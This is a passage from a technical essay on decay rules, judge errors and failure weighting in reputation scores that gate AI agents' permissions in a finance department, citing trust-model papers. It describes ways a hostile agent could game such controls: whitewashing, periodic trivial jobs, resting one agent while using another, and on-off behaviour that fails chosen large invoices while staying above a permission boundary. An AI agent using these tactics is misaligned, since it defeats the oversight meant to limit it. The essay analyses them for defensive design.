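|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers confidence only | 0.86 | Never | 0.14 | Unchanged |
| Fades outcomes, keeps the prior | 0.84 | 120 days | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Pulls the score to neutral, κ = 0 | 0.70 | 19 days | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Pulls the score to neutral, κ = 0.3 | 0.83 | 135 days | 0.17 | 0.5 |
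| Pulls the score to zero | 0.47 | 8 days | 0.07 | 0 |

Outcome fading and the neutral pull both move a score toward 0.5, but at very different speeds. When 45% of the evidence has faded, the invoice agent still has the equivalent of 11 real outcomes against 2 imaginary ones, so its score barely moves. Under outcome fading, the score takes 230 days to fall to 0.70. The neutral pull, at the same 45%, removes almost half of the distance to 0.5. A designer who copies a rate from one kind of rule to another will therefore get a very different policy.

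The rules also rest on different assumptions about how agents change. Reducing the weight of every outcome suits an agent that drifts, because each old job gradually becomes less informative. The hazard model assumes sudden changes, so on day 60 the invoice agent's record has a 45% chance of being worthless and is otherwise as informative as ever.

This affects the cautious bound more than the mean. Suppose an agent that has changed is equally likely to have any reliability from 0 to 1. Combining the two possibilities gives the invoice agent a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so the cautious bound, the mean minus one standard deviation, is 0.43. The same bound is 0.77 under confidence-only decay and 0.74 under outcome fading. If sudden changes are the main worry, both rules leave the department far too confident about an idle agent.

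### Bad records that improve with waiting

The neutral pull without the adjustment for long records raises the bad agent's score from 0.14 to 0.30 in 60 days, without any new evidence of good performance. Outcome fading raises it only to 0.16 in that time, but to 0.42 after a year. Both methods gradually reduce the influence of the agent's record, so its score moves toward that of an unknown agent.

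With a prior of 0.5, waiting never makes the bad agent score higher than a new one. Since the finance department's lowest tier extends up to 0.60, the bad agent gains no permissions by waiting. The rise in its score matters more if there are tiers below 0.5, or if the coordinating agent picks whichever available agent has the highest score.

A high prior makes the problem much worse. If a copy of a well-tested agent started with the earlier example's prior of 0.80 and then had 2 jobs accepted and 18 rejected, it would score 10/30, or 0.33. Under outcome fading, its score would rise to 0.60 after 161 days without work, and the department would let it prepare real ledger entries.

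Keeping an agent's score from rising while it is silent is useful only if the system also makes whitewashing difficult, because an agent that takes a new identity returns to the prior at once.

### Ways to stop a bad record from fading

The simplest remedy is to let inactivity lower a score but never raise it. The system uses the lower of the decayed score and the score after the last outcome. With scores pulled toward neutral, the invoice agent still falls to 0.70, while the bad agent stays at 0.14.

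This makes the score a biased estimate, since some bad agents improve while idle. The bias is defensible because someone who has repaired an agent will usually say so and ask for another chance, while an intruder who has stolen its key will not report the theft. There is therefore little reason to assume a repair that nobody has reported.

An agent can get around the limit if its stored outcomes keep fading while the limit is in force. After 230 days, only a tenth of the bad agent's record is left. Its score is still 0.14, but two accepted jobs would then raise it to 0.53, compared with 0.21 without the wait. A program loses almost nothing by waiting, so an attacker could rest one agent while using another. A designer can prevent this by keeping failures at full weight until the agent has completed a minimum number of new jobs.

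Another remedy is to fade failures more slowly than successes. If successes fade at 0.01 a day and failures at 0.005, the bad agent's score dips to 0.13 by day 60 and rises to only 0.21 after a year. The invoice agent's score falls to 0.81 by day 60 and below 0.80 after 75 days, so this remedy also lowers good agents' scores more than fading both outcomes at the same rate would.

However, this lowers the scores of agents that never stop working, because old failures stay in the record for longer than successes and pile up. An agent that completes many jobs a day and gets 90% of them right would settle at a score of about 0.82. The department could lower its tier boundaries to compensate, but the score would no longer estimate the chance that the next job will be good.

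When recording new outcomes, Iftekhar and colleagues give less weight to successes that look suspicious, such as repeated deals between the same two companies. They count every failure in full, because colluding companies could otherwise use the discount to soften their own failures. This supports treating failures more strictly, but their experiment didn't involve fading failures and successes at different speeds. Trust State Protocol rules out different speeds because it requires decay to depend only on the current score and the time elapsed.

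Serious violations are better recorded separately from the score. If the agent with 200 jobs deliberately sends payroll data to an outsider and the system counts this as one more rejected job, its score falls from 0.896 to 0.892. Decay would then gradually erase even that small drop. A separate record can block the agent's access, whatever its score, until a person has reviewed the incident.

Johnson's protocol keeps a permanent record of each agent's actions and sanctions, and repeated violations lead from warnings to suspension and eventually a ban. He reports that no agent in his simulations did enough to trigger even the lowest sanction, so the mechanism is untested. But his results tables show about 3% to 7% of honest or malfunctioning agents receiving sanctions, which doesn't fit that account.

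### The case for forgiveness

A score that never recovers while an agent is dormant can exclude the agent permanently, because an agent without work can't raise its score. The exclusion may also be a mistake, since the bad agent's 18 failures could all have come from one faulty prompt that its owner has since corrected, or from a reviewer who applied the wrong rules.

In *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004) studied networks in which devices pass on each other's messages and may refuse to deal with a device that misbehaves. Each device keeps its own record of the others and periodically shrinks both the good and bad parts of a record when it has nothing new to add. Buchegger and Le Boudec wanted excluded devices to be able to redeem themselves even when no other device was interacting with them.

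This is confidence-only decay, so it can't achieve that aim by itself. Buchegger and Le Boudec's devices classify one another by the mean, which doesn't change when both parts shrink equally. The shrinking does speed up redemption once an excluded device gets another chance. In the finance department, the bad agent would need 16 accepted jobs in a row to get back to 0.5 if it started straight after its last failure, but only 9 if it started after 60 idle days. Buchegger and Le Boudec expect such chances to arise because devices hold different opinions, so they are unlikely to all exclude the same device.

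Forgiving an agent because time has passed makes most sense in an open network where an excluded device has nobody to appeal to. A company usually knows who owns an agent and can ask what went wrong. It can also give a repaired agent some supervised jobs to see whether it has improved. Waiting provides no evidence of improvement, so a repaired agent and an abandoned one are treated the same way.

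Johnson makes a similar distinction between malfunctioning and malicious agents. His protocol puts an agent that makes random errors in quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. If the owner repairs the agent in time, it can return to full participation without a sanction. Otherwise it faces the normal penalties. He didn't measure whether this works, but tying forgiveness to a repair seems better than tying it to a date.

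### Matching the rule to the decision

A system can store one record for each agent and calculate different numbers from it. The record must include the good and bad outcomes with their dates, and a separate list of serious violations. The finance department can then use a different rule for each decision.

To choose between agents for a batch of invoices, the coordinating agent needs an estimate of how well each is likely to perform now. The neutral pull is the best fit, with κ set to zero and the neutral value set to the reliability the department expects of an agent that has changed. If the stakes are low, letting a bad agent's score rise slightly does little harm, because the agent will still rank below most others.

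Reviewers need to know how much evidence is left to decide how much of a returning agent's work to check, and both confidence-only decay and outcome fading provide this. On day 60, the invoice agent's total evidence has fallen from 22 to about 12 under confidence-only decay and 13 under outcome fading, so reviewers have good reason to check more of its jobs than they did before the break. Outcome fading is safer for long silences because it never leaves an agent with a high score but less evidence than a newcomer.

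Permission to post to the ledger without approval requires a cautious bound that silence can lower but not raise, and a clear list of serious violations. Outcome fading is adequate if the department's agents mostly drift. If the department is mainly worried about a replaced model or a stolen key, it should calculate the bound from the hazard model. That gives the invoice agent 0.43 on day 60, which is too low for unsupervised posting.

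Decay towards zero is suitable for deciding whether an outside component needs another security review. The department could schedule a review for when a skill's score falls to half its starting value, which takes 69 days at the default rate. It should keep that score separate from the ones it uses to compare agents, so that a reliable tool with no recent updates doesn't rank below an unknown one.

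## Setting the clock and the rate of decay

The comparison of decay rules used an illustrative rate of 0.01 a day throughout. Before replacing it, a designer has to decide whether decay should run on completed jobs, fixed periods or calendar time.

### Jobs, periods and elapsed time

Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor, *f*, reduces an outcome's weight with each later job the agent does, so after *n* more jobs the weight is *f*ⁿ. A dormant agent does no more jobs, so *n* stops rising and its score stays the same, whatever the value of *f*.

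A per-job clock also runs at very different speeds for different agents. With a decay factor of 0.9 per job, an outcome loses half its weight after about 6.6 later jobs. An agent that does 100 jobs a day reaches that point in about 95 minutes, while an agent that does one job a quarter takes about 20 months.

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, distinguish this clock from two others. A later relative of the Beta system, which handles more than two kinds of outcome, ages its ratings once per period. Their own system, Cairn, is a shared service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. It ages ratings by elapsed time.

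A periodic clock does affect dormant agents, because the period ends whether or not anyone has worked. Its main weakness is that work done just before a period ends ages too soon. With monthly periods, a job from 31 March is already one period old on 1 April. Shorter periods reduce the problem, and many systems that update in regular time steps use them. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025), which estimates trust among agents that pool their sensor readings, adjusts every trust estimate at each step before applying new measurements. One version of the adjustment moves the Beta parameters partway back to the prior, so uncertainty grows when no measurements arrive. The paper claims that no earlier model of this kind existed for multi-agent trust, but Liu described one in 2018 that multiplies the previous trust value by a forgetting factor at each step and adds random variation.

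FIRE, a trust model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt published in 2006, uses elapsed time. It stores each rating with its date and gives it this weight:

weight = exp(−age/λ)

Here λ is a length of time that the designer chooses. With λ at 100 days, a 10-day-old rating has a weight of 0.90 and a 40-day-old rating has a weight of 0.67.

A calendar clock may not lower a dormant agent's score at all. Suppose an agent has a perfect rating from 10 days ago and a rating of zero from 40 days ago, with a weighted average of 0.57. After 60 more days of silence, both weights have shrunk by the same proportion, so the average is still 0.57. The score changes only if something else in the formula keeps its weight while the ratings lose theirs, as the imaginary outcomes do in outcome fading.

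### How Cairn's clock works

Cairn keeps the imaginary outcomes at full weight. Ratings have a half-life of three days, so a rating counts for half as much after three days and a quarter as much after six. Cairn also uses a confidence value, *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the total weight of the remaining ratings, to pull the score further towards 0.5.

If the invoice agent's 20 outcomes were all fresh, Cairn would give the agent a trust score of 0.82. The score would fall below 0.80 within a day and reach 0.68 after six days. After 12 days, the agent's confidence value would drop below 0.3, the level at which Cairn stops recommending it. By day 60, the agent would look the same as an unknown one.

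A short half-life also limits how much trust an active agent can earn. With a three-day half-life, an agent that receives one perfect rating a day never accumulates the weight of more than about five ratings, because old ones fade as fast as new ones arrive. Its score levels off at 0.72, too low for it to post to the finance department's ledger. Three days may suit a public tool that many agents rate every day. However, Cairn's live collection had 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, or about four each, and four fresh ratings fall below the confidence level in five days.

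The half-life also determines how soon a bad agent gets another chance. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly at first and then always answered wrongly. The system caught 95% of them within the simulated period. Other agents then mostly avoided them, so the evidence against them faded until an agent tried them again and caught them again. These repeated trials produce more wrong answers, but preventing them can make bad agents harder to detect. When agents used only peers above a minimum score and confidence, low-rated peers received no more work and produced no more evidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect, detection of persistent liars was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.07 with this filter.

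Chard and colleagues also followed one agent through a period of inactivity. Cairn calculates decay whenever someone requests a score, but saves the result only when a new rating arrives. Programs that requested the score each time received values that fell smoothly towards 0.5. In programs that kept a saved copy, the score stayed the same until the next rating, when the whole drop appeared at once. The finance department could easily make the same mistake by recalculating an agent's tier only after a job. A dormant agent would then keep its old permissions, whatever clock the formula uses. The department has to recalculate the tier on a timer or each time the agent requests access.

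### Converting rates into half-lives

Half-lives are easier to compare than rates or factors. The conversions are:

- For a decay rate per day, half-life = 0.693/rate, in days.
- For a forgetting factor *f*, half-life = ln(0.5)/ln(*f*), in jobs or periods.
- For FIRE's λ, half-life = 0.693 × λ, in the same unit as λ.

A decay rate of 0.01 a day gives a half-life of 69 days, as does FIRE's formula with λ set to 100 days. Liu's survey mentions a forgetting factor of 0.85, which gives a half-life of 4.3 steps. That is about four hours or four months, depending on whether a step is an hour or a month, so another designer can't reuse the factor without knowing how long a step is.

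Designers also use λ for different things. For Bhardwaj and for Chard and colleagues, it is a rate, so a larger λ means faster forgetting, but in FIRE it means slower forgetting. If Bhardwaj's 0.01 were used in FIRE's formula, with age in days, every rating would lose half its weight in ten minutes.

### The shape of the curve

Decay doesn't have to be exponential. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) mentions two alternatives, a linear decline and a buffer that keeps only the most recent outcomes. A designer could also add a grace period before decay begins. The table shows how much weight an outcome keeps at different ages, with each curve set so that the main loss happens around day 60.

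| Shape | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, half-life of 60 days | 92% | 71% | 50% | 35% | 13% |
| Linear, reaching zero on day 120 | 94% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Fixed window of 60 days | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grace period of 30 days, then a half-life of 30 days | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 3% |

If the weight stands for the chance that an agent hasn't changed, the shape of the decay curve implies when changes are likely to happen. Exponential decay fits a constant hazard rate, so an agent idle for 100 days is no more likely to change tomorrow than one that stopped work yesterday. It is also simple to run, because the system can store one total and one date and calculate the decay over any idle period in a single step.

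A linear decline implies that an agent becomes more likely to change the longer it is silent. In the table's example, the daily hazard rate is 1 in 120 at the start, 1 in 60 on day 60 and 1 in 10 on day 110. This might suit an agent whose key expires on a known date, but there is little reason to expect a rising hazard rate elsewhere. A fixed window implies that no agent changes before the deadline and that every agent has changed by the time it passes. A window is easy to explain to an agent's owner, but few agents behave like that. A window that counts the last 50 jobs instead of the last 60 days has the same flaw as a per-job forgetting factor, because an agent's last 50 jobs stay in the window for as long as it is dormant.

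A grace period keeps weekends and other ordinary gaps from affecting an agent's permissions. However, an intruder can use a stolen key as easily during the grace period as after it. Also, if the period restarts with each job, an agent with a 30-day grace period could do one trivial job every 29 days and keep its whole record at full weight for years. Measuring the age of each outcome separately prevents this, because old outcomes lose weight even if the agent has worked recently.

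### Fast reactions and steady scores

The right decay rate for an active agent depends on how quickly the score has to react and how much random movement the system can tolerate. An exponentially weighted average shows the trade-off between the two. After each job, the new average is the forgetting factor times the old average, plus one minus the forgetting factor times the new outcome, which is 1 for an accepted job and 0 for a rejected one.

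Suppose an agent has been getting 95% of its jobs right and then drops to 50%. After *n* more jobs, the expected value of its average is 0.5 + 0.45 × *f*ⁿ. Before the drop, the average varies by chance around 0.95, with a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 × (1 − *f*)/(1 + *f*)).

| Forgetting factor | Half-life in jobs | Jobs until the average falls below 0.80 | Random variation before the drop |
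|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 8 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 41 | 0.015 |

With a factor of 0.9, the average crosses the boundary after 4 jobs instead of 41, but it is about three times as noisy as with 0.99, so good agents lose permissions. At 0.9, two rejections in a row lower an average from 0.95 to 0.77. An agent that gets 95% of its jobs right will have two in a row about once every 400 jobs, so a busy agent would regularly lose its permission to post for no good reason. At 0.99, losing it would take 18 rejections in a row.

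Forgetting also limits how certain a system can be about an agent. When old outcomes fade by a constant factor *f*, their total weight can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), which is 10 for a factor of 0.9. ElSalamouny and colleagues write that a Beta score with this factor is never more certain than one without forgetting after eight outcomes, although their formula gives ten. A cautious lower bound would therefore stay well below the score even for an agent with thousands of successful jobs.

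A calendar clock doesn't avoid the conflict. If the agent with 100 jobs a day had a half-life of 69 days and no other forgetting, its average would need about 40 days, or some 4,000 jobs, to fall from 0.95 to 0.80. A system with both busy and dormant agents needs both clocks, which it can combine by multiplying them:

weight of an outcome = *f*^(number of later jobs) × exp(−*h* × age in days)

The factor *f* lets new evidence replace old while an agent works, and the hazard rate *h* reduces the weight of its record while it is idle. Because the two can be set separately, making the score react faster to bad work doesn't make it fall faster during a holiday.

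### When forgetting makes predictions better

ElSalamouny and colleagues complained that designers were using decay without any theory of when it helps. They tested decay against a hidden Markov model, in which an agent is in one of a fixed number of states that nobody else can see. Each state has its own probability of a good outcome. Between jobs, the agent may move to another state, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. They also assumed that the agent can eventually reach every state from every other, that it doesn't move through them in a fixed cycle, and that its record is very long.

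Under these assumptions, they derived an exact formula for the average squared difference between the Beta score with forgetting and the real probability that the next job will be good. They then applied it to an agent with four states, in which it succeeds 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. The agent stays in its current state with a certain probability and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random.

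The table uses their formula to compare several forgetting factors for this agent. The error is the square root of the average squared difference, so 0.20 means the score is typically off by about 20 percentage points.

| Chance of staying in the same state | Average stay | Error at 0.5 | Error at 0.9 | Error at 0.99 | Error without forgetting | Best factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 jobs | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | No forgetting |
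| 90% | 10 jobs | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 100 jobs | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 jobs | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

If an agent changes state almost every time, forgetting old results only makes predictions worse. Its last few jobs are of little use in predicting the next one, so its long-run average is the best available prediction. ElSalamouny and colleagues found this in every example where the agent was more likely to change state than to stay in the same one.

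They also write that the plain Beta score beats any amount of decay when an agent is very stable. Their formula supports this only for an agent that never changes. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of staying in the same state from one job to the next, the error is 0.38 without decay and 0.08 with the best decay factor. The formula describes a very long record, in which the agent has changed state many times. Without decay, the score therefore settles at 0.5, the average of the four states, whichever state the agent is in. Their advice is sounder for short records. An agent that changes about once in 1,000 jobs and has done only 20 is probably still in its original state, so there is little reason to discount its earlier jobs.

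The best memory is also shorter than Buchegger and Le Boudec's rule suggests. They proposed a factor of 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of outcomes over which an agent's behaviour stays the same. If *m* is the average stay of 100 jobs, the rule gives a factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.28. A factor of 0.87 would halve that error. In this example, a stay 100 times longer calls for a memory only about 8 times longer. However, the four states are very far apart, which makes changes easy to spot. If an agent's good and bad states were 90% and 80%, telling them apart would take a longer memory.

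The analysis counts time in jobs, so it doesn't cover dormancy. It is easy to extend if the agent can also change state on idle days. Each idle day then lowers the chance that the agent is still in its last known state, and its expected reliability moves towards the long-run average of its states. For the four-state agent, expected reliability follows the same curve as the earlier hazard-rate formula, with that average as *b*.

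### Windows and the incentive to behave well

The length of the memory can also change how an agent's owner behaves. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari study sellers whose public score averages the ratings from a fixed number of past sales, called the window. A dishonest sale brings in more money immediately, while an honest one improves the score and so raises later prices. Aperjis and Johari look for the window that makes honesty more profitable under the widest range of conditions, which may not be the window that best predicts the next sale.

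A long window does less than a short one to deter a seller who is about to leave. With a window of 10 sales, one bad rating lowers the average by 0.1 for the next 10 sales, while with a window of 100 it lowers the average by 0.01 for the next 100. The total loss is the same for a seller who stays, but one who leaves after 20 sales suffers all of it with the short window and only a fifth with the long one.

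This applies to a multi-agent system only if someone, such as an outside company paid to supply agents, gains from an agent's permissions and can choose how it behaves. Accuracy is the better guide for the finance department's own agents. Aperjis and Johari's window also moves only when a sale takes place, so it has no effect on a seller who stops trading.

### A forgetting factor tested on negotiating agents

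*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared forgetting factors using records from language-model agents. In each negotiation game, five agents represented organisations that had to agree on a project, such as a permit scheme for delivery hubs. They negotiated five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes within 15 rounds. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail but had to keep up a plausible public position. The same five agents played 20 games in a row, and each experimental condition had 10 such series. The agents carried over only trust scores between games and did not see transcripts of earlier ones.

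After each game, every agent counted the good and bad conduct it had seen from each of the others, such as keeping a commitment or contradicting an earlier endorsement. Ordinary code then turned the counts into a Beta score. Each game added one unit of evidence in total, however many observations an agent reported about another. Decay was also measured in games. After each one, the code multiplied all older evidence by 0.9, even if an agent had reported nothing.

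Sarker and colleagues then recalculated the scores from the logged evidence using other factors. They counted a detection when an honest agent trusted the saboteur less than it trusted every other honest agent, with ties counting as failures. Misidentification is the share of honest agents ranked below the saboteur. Separation is the gap between the average trust in honest agents and the trust in the saboteur. The results are averages across models, conditions and games.

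| Forgetting factor | Detection | Misidentification | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 3.9% | 0.178 |
| 0.7 | 89.8% | 2.5% | 0.218 |
| 0.9 | 91.0% | 2.0% | 0.271 |
| 1.0 (no forgetting) | 89.8% | 2.0% | 0.296 |

Detection peaked at a forgetting factor of 0.9, while separation kept rising as forgetting slowed. Heavy forgetting reduces separation because it leaves little evidence to outweigh the two imaginary outcomes. At a factor of 0.5, the total evidence cannot exceed two units, so every score lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

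A factor of 0.9 beat no forgetting by only 1.2 percentage points, which is weak support for forgetting. The saboteur's goal never changed during a series, so the experiment didn't test the situation in which forgetting should help most. The agents had also negotiated using scores based on 0.9. A different factor might have changed their votes and the evidence they produced, and replaying old logs can't show that. The experiment didn't test dormancy either, since all five agents took part in every game.

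A similar replay with a moving average gave a different pattern. Each agent's language model judged the others directly, and the new score combined the old score with the latest judgement. When the old score's share rose from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, detection rose from 85.0% to 88.0% and 92.2%, but separation fell from 0.327 to 0.304 and 0.207. A moving average that gives the old score a large share is slow to leave its starting value. At 0.9, the initial score of 0.5 still has 59% of the weight after five games. The same factor therefore increases separation in one formula and reduces it in another, so a designer shouldn't copy a factor without copying its formula.

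Small differences in detection may not matter much. In one comparison, when detection rose from 75% to 89%, the agreement rate rose by only 3.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Without instructions on how to use the scores, agents that had them did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents without them. With instructions, agreement rose by up to 23 points, but the gain depended on the model. A designer with limited time would probably gain more from deciding what each score should permit than from choosing between 0.9 and 0.95.

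### Estimating a rate from records

An organisation's own records are a better guide than published settings, which were chosen for systems unlike a finance department's agents. Cairn's half-life is three days because it applies to tools that many agents rate, while Bhardwaj's default works out at 69 days because it applies to software that nobody updates.

The department can estimate a hazard rate by dividing the number of relevant changes by the time over which it watched for them. Suppose it has 180 days of logs for 40 agents, or 7,200 agent-days, and the logs show 54 changes to models, prompts, tools and invoice formats. Most of these will have made no difference, so the department compares each agent's success rate before and after each change and counts only the 18 changes that altered it noticeably. The estimated hazard rate is 18/7,200, or 0.25% a day, which gives a half-life of about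 277 days.

An estimate from 18 events is rough. If changes occur independently, the 95% range for the half-life is about 175 to 470 days. The takeover rate is even harder to estimate, because the department may never have seen a takeover. Zero takeovers in 7,200 agent-days is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.04% a day, or one takeover per agent every seven years. Incident records from similar organisations can help, although they miss attacks that nobody discovered.

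Update logs also miss changes that nobody recorded. The department can look for these by comparing the first jobs of returning agents with their earlier records. If 5 of 25 agents have changed after about 60 idle days, the hazard rate is −ln(1 − 5/25)/60, or 0.37% a day. The difference between this and the 0.25% from the logs would roughly indicate how many changes the logs miss, though with only five changed agents it could also be due to chance.

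An apparent change in an agent may really be a change in its reviewers. *Optimal Aggregation of Consumer Ratings* (Dai, Jin and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem in restaurant reviews. Its method allows for changes in a restaurant's quality over time, and for reviewers who differ in strictness and accuracy and are influenced by earlier reviews. If the department's strictest reviewer takes over the invoice agent's work in March, the agent's success rate will fall even if the agent has not changed. Having two reviewers check some of the same jobs would reveal the difference in strictness.

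A single decay rate would be wrong for most agents. An agent that reads documents from outside the company is exposed to new formats, and one with a permanent key has a higher risk of takeover than one whose key expires daily. Few agents will have enough recorded changes for a separate estimate, so the department should group similar agents and estimate one rate per group. It should also repeat the estimate after a major event, such as a switch to a new model provider.

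The last adjustment accounts for an agent's normal schedule. An expected silence carries less risk of an unnoticed takeover, but providers update models and suppliers change formats regardless of when an agent is due to run.

The department can therefore use a basic decay rate that always applies and add an extra rate once an agent is overdue. It could call an agent overdue when it has been silent for longer than 95% of its past gaps between jobs. Suppose the basic rate is 0.25% a day, the extra rate is 0.5% a day, and the invoice agent, which used to work every day, counts as overdue after 7 days. After 60 days of silence, the chance that it hasn't changed is exp(−0.0025 × 60 − 0.005 × 53), or 66%. Its score, which decays toward a neutral value of 0.5, falls from 0.86 to 0.74, and it loses its permission to post to the ledger.

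Only the basic rate would apply to a quarterly agent with the same record on day 60. Its score would be 0.81, so it would keep its permission. By its next run on day 90, the score would have fallen to 0.79, just below the 0.80 boundary. Adjusting the rate to keep the agent above the boundary would defeat the purpose of estimating the rate. The agent needs either a longer record or a check before each quarterly run.

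## Updating the score when an agent acts, and catching one that has been compromised

New outcomes move a score much faster than decay does. At a hazard rate of 1% a day, a day of inactivity takes less than 0.004 off the invoice agent's 0.86, while one rejected job takes off almost 0.04. The score therefore depends on whoever judges the jobs, and a hostile agent can manage its score by choosing when to behave well.

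### Who judges the outcome

People check the invoice agent's work, but many systems leave the judging to automated tests, the next agent in line or a separate language model. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) calls an answer "confident-wrong" when it is fluent, well-formed and false, with no sign of doubt. A system that counts every completed job as a success will reward such answers. In Mittal's design, an outcome changes an agent's reputation only when something else corroborates it, such as a later check or a test task with a known answer.

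Judges make mistakes too, and these pass straight into the score. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the judge wrongly rejects a share *e* of its good jobs, and the judge wrongly accepts a share *m* of its bad ones, then:

recorded success rate = *p* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*) × *m*

Suppose a reviewer rejects 5% of good jobs and misses 30% of bad ones. An agent with a true rate of 0.90 gets a recorded rate of 0.885, and one with a true rate of 0.60 gets 0.69, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.20. Reviewing more jobs doesn't correct this error, because the score settles on the wrong number while the range around it narrows. The department can correct it by having a more careful reviewer recheck a sample of jobs, using the results to estimate *e* and *m*, and solving the equation for *p*.

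Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time, but if they always err on the same jobs, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Mittal warns that agents with the same training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so three copies of one model are a poor choice of judges.

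Some judges are also dishonest. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, compared two ways of weighting ratings in a network where the members rate one another. One, like Jøsang and Ismail's, gives more weight to raters with good reputations, but a member can do excellent work and still lie about its competitors. The other gives more weight to raters whose past ratings resemble one's own:

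similarity = 1 − √(average squared difference between the two sets of ratings)

If one department rates three agents 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and another rates them 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, their similarity is 0.70. In simulations, this method did better than the first when many members were malicious or when they colluded, because a ring that praises only its own members disagrees with everyone outside it. But a rater who spots a fault that others have missed also looks dissimilar, so the first warning about an agent may carry little weight.

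### Giving important jobs more weight

Jøsang and Ismail's idea of letting valuable transactions count for more also appears in PeerTrust, a model that *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks* describes. In a Beta score, it becomes a weight on each outcome. The following rule also includes a forgetting factor and an extra weight for failures:

new *r* = *f* × old *r* + *w* × *x*

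new *s* = *f* × old *s* + *w* × *k* × (1 − *x*)

Here *x* is the outcome, from 0 (bad job) to 1 (good job), *w* is the weight for what was at stake, *k* is the extra weight for failures, and *f* is the forgetting factor. The score is still (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2). When *f*, *w* and *k* are all 1, this is the plain Beta score.

Suppose an agent gets 40 small invoices right and two large ones wrong. The plain score is 41/44, or 0.93. If small invoices have a weight of 0.1 and large ones a weight of 5, *r* is 4 and *s* is 10, so the score is 5/16, or 0.31. The low score is a better guide to how the agent will handle the next large invoice, but it is too low for small ones. The weighting also counts two failures as ten independent ones, which overstates the evidence behind the score. If there is enough evidence, separate scores for small and large jobs avoid both problems.

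A moving average can take account of severity as well. Jamshidi (2026), in *SGTO-MAS*, a method for choosing which language-model agents should answer a query, uses this update:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × (*S* − *R*)

*S* measures how well the agent complied with its rules, and *R* is a weighted sum of penalties for false statements, unsafe tool use, data leaks and susceptibility to malicious instructions. The result stays between 0 and 1.

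With λ at 0.9, a good job raises the invoice agent's score from 0.86 to 0.87. A job with *S* at 0 and no penalty lowers it to 0.77, and if the agent also leaks data, with *R* at 1, the score falls to 0.67. Even that leak would leave the agent in the finance department's middle tier, because a single job has only a tenth of the weight. This is another reason to record serious violations separately.

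Jamshidi also multiplies the score by 1 − exp(−*n*/ς), where *n* is the number of interactions the agent has ever had and ς is a constant. This keeps newcomers from gaining high trust after a few lucky jobs. Since *n* never falls, an agent that has been dormant for a year gets as much credit for experience as it did on the last day it worked.

### Counting failures more heavily than successes

Many designers make trust slow to gain and quick to lose. The simplest way is to add a fixed amount, *a*, for each success and subtract a larger amount, *b*, for each failure. If failures make up a share *q* of outcomes, the average change per job is (1 − *q*) × *a* − *q* × *b*. The score holds level when this is zero, which happens when:

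*q* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* at 0.01 and *b* at 0.05, the break-even failure rate is 1 in 6, or about 17%. An agent that fails one job in seven gains 0.06 and loses 0.05 over those seven jobs, so its score rises. One that fails one job in five gains 0.04 and loses 0.05 over those five jobs, so its score falls.

After enough jobs, such a score shows only which side of the break-even point an agent is on, not how reliable it is. Agents that fail 2% and 12% of their jobs both drift up to the maximum, though the second takes longer. A designer should therefore decide what failure rate is tolerable and set *a* and *b* to match. For a break-even point of 5%, *b* has to be 19 times *a*. If *a* is 0.01, a single failure then lowers an agent's score from 0.95 to 0.76, and an agent with the invoice agent's 10% failure rate eventually falls to the minimum.

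When failures have extra weight, the Beta score instead settles between the extremes, at a level that depends on the failure rate. For an agent that gets 90% of its jobs right, the long-run score is 0.64 if failures count five times as much as successes, and 0.47 if they count ten times as much. The score still ranks agents correctly, but tier boundaries chosen for the unweighted score no longer make sense.

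*On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (Gholami, Torkzaban and Baras, 2021) instead creates the asymmetry by making failures fade more slowly than successes. With forgetting factors of 0.9 per job for successes and 0.95 for failures, a failure has its normal effect at first but takes about twice as long to fade as a success.

### Why on-off behaviour defeats a simple average

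An agent with on-off behaviour exploits the gap between its score and the boundary it must stay above. An agent with 180 accepted jobs and no rejections has a plain Beta score of 0.99. It could then fail 44 jobs in a row and still be above the 0.80 boundary. After that, it could stay near the boundary indefinitely by doing four good jobs for every bad one.

An honest but mediocre agent that fails 20% of its jobs at random would have the same score. But the hostile agent can choose which 20% to fail, such as the invoices with the largest payments, and the average doesn't reflect that choice.

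Fixed steps don't solve the problem either. They only change the share of jobs an agent can do badly while keeping a high score, to just under *a*/(*a* + *b*). Shortening the memory makes the score drop sooner, but also lets it recover sooner.

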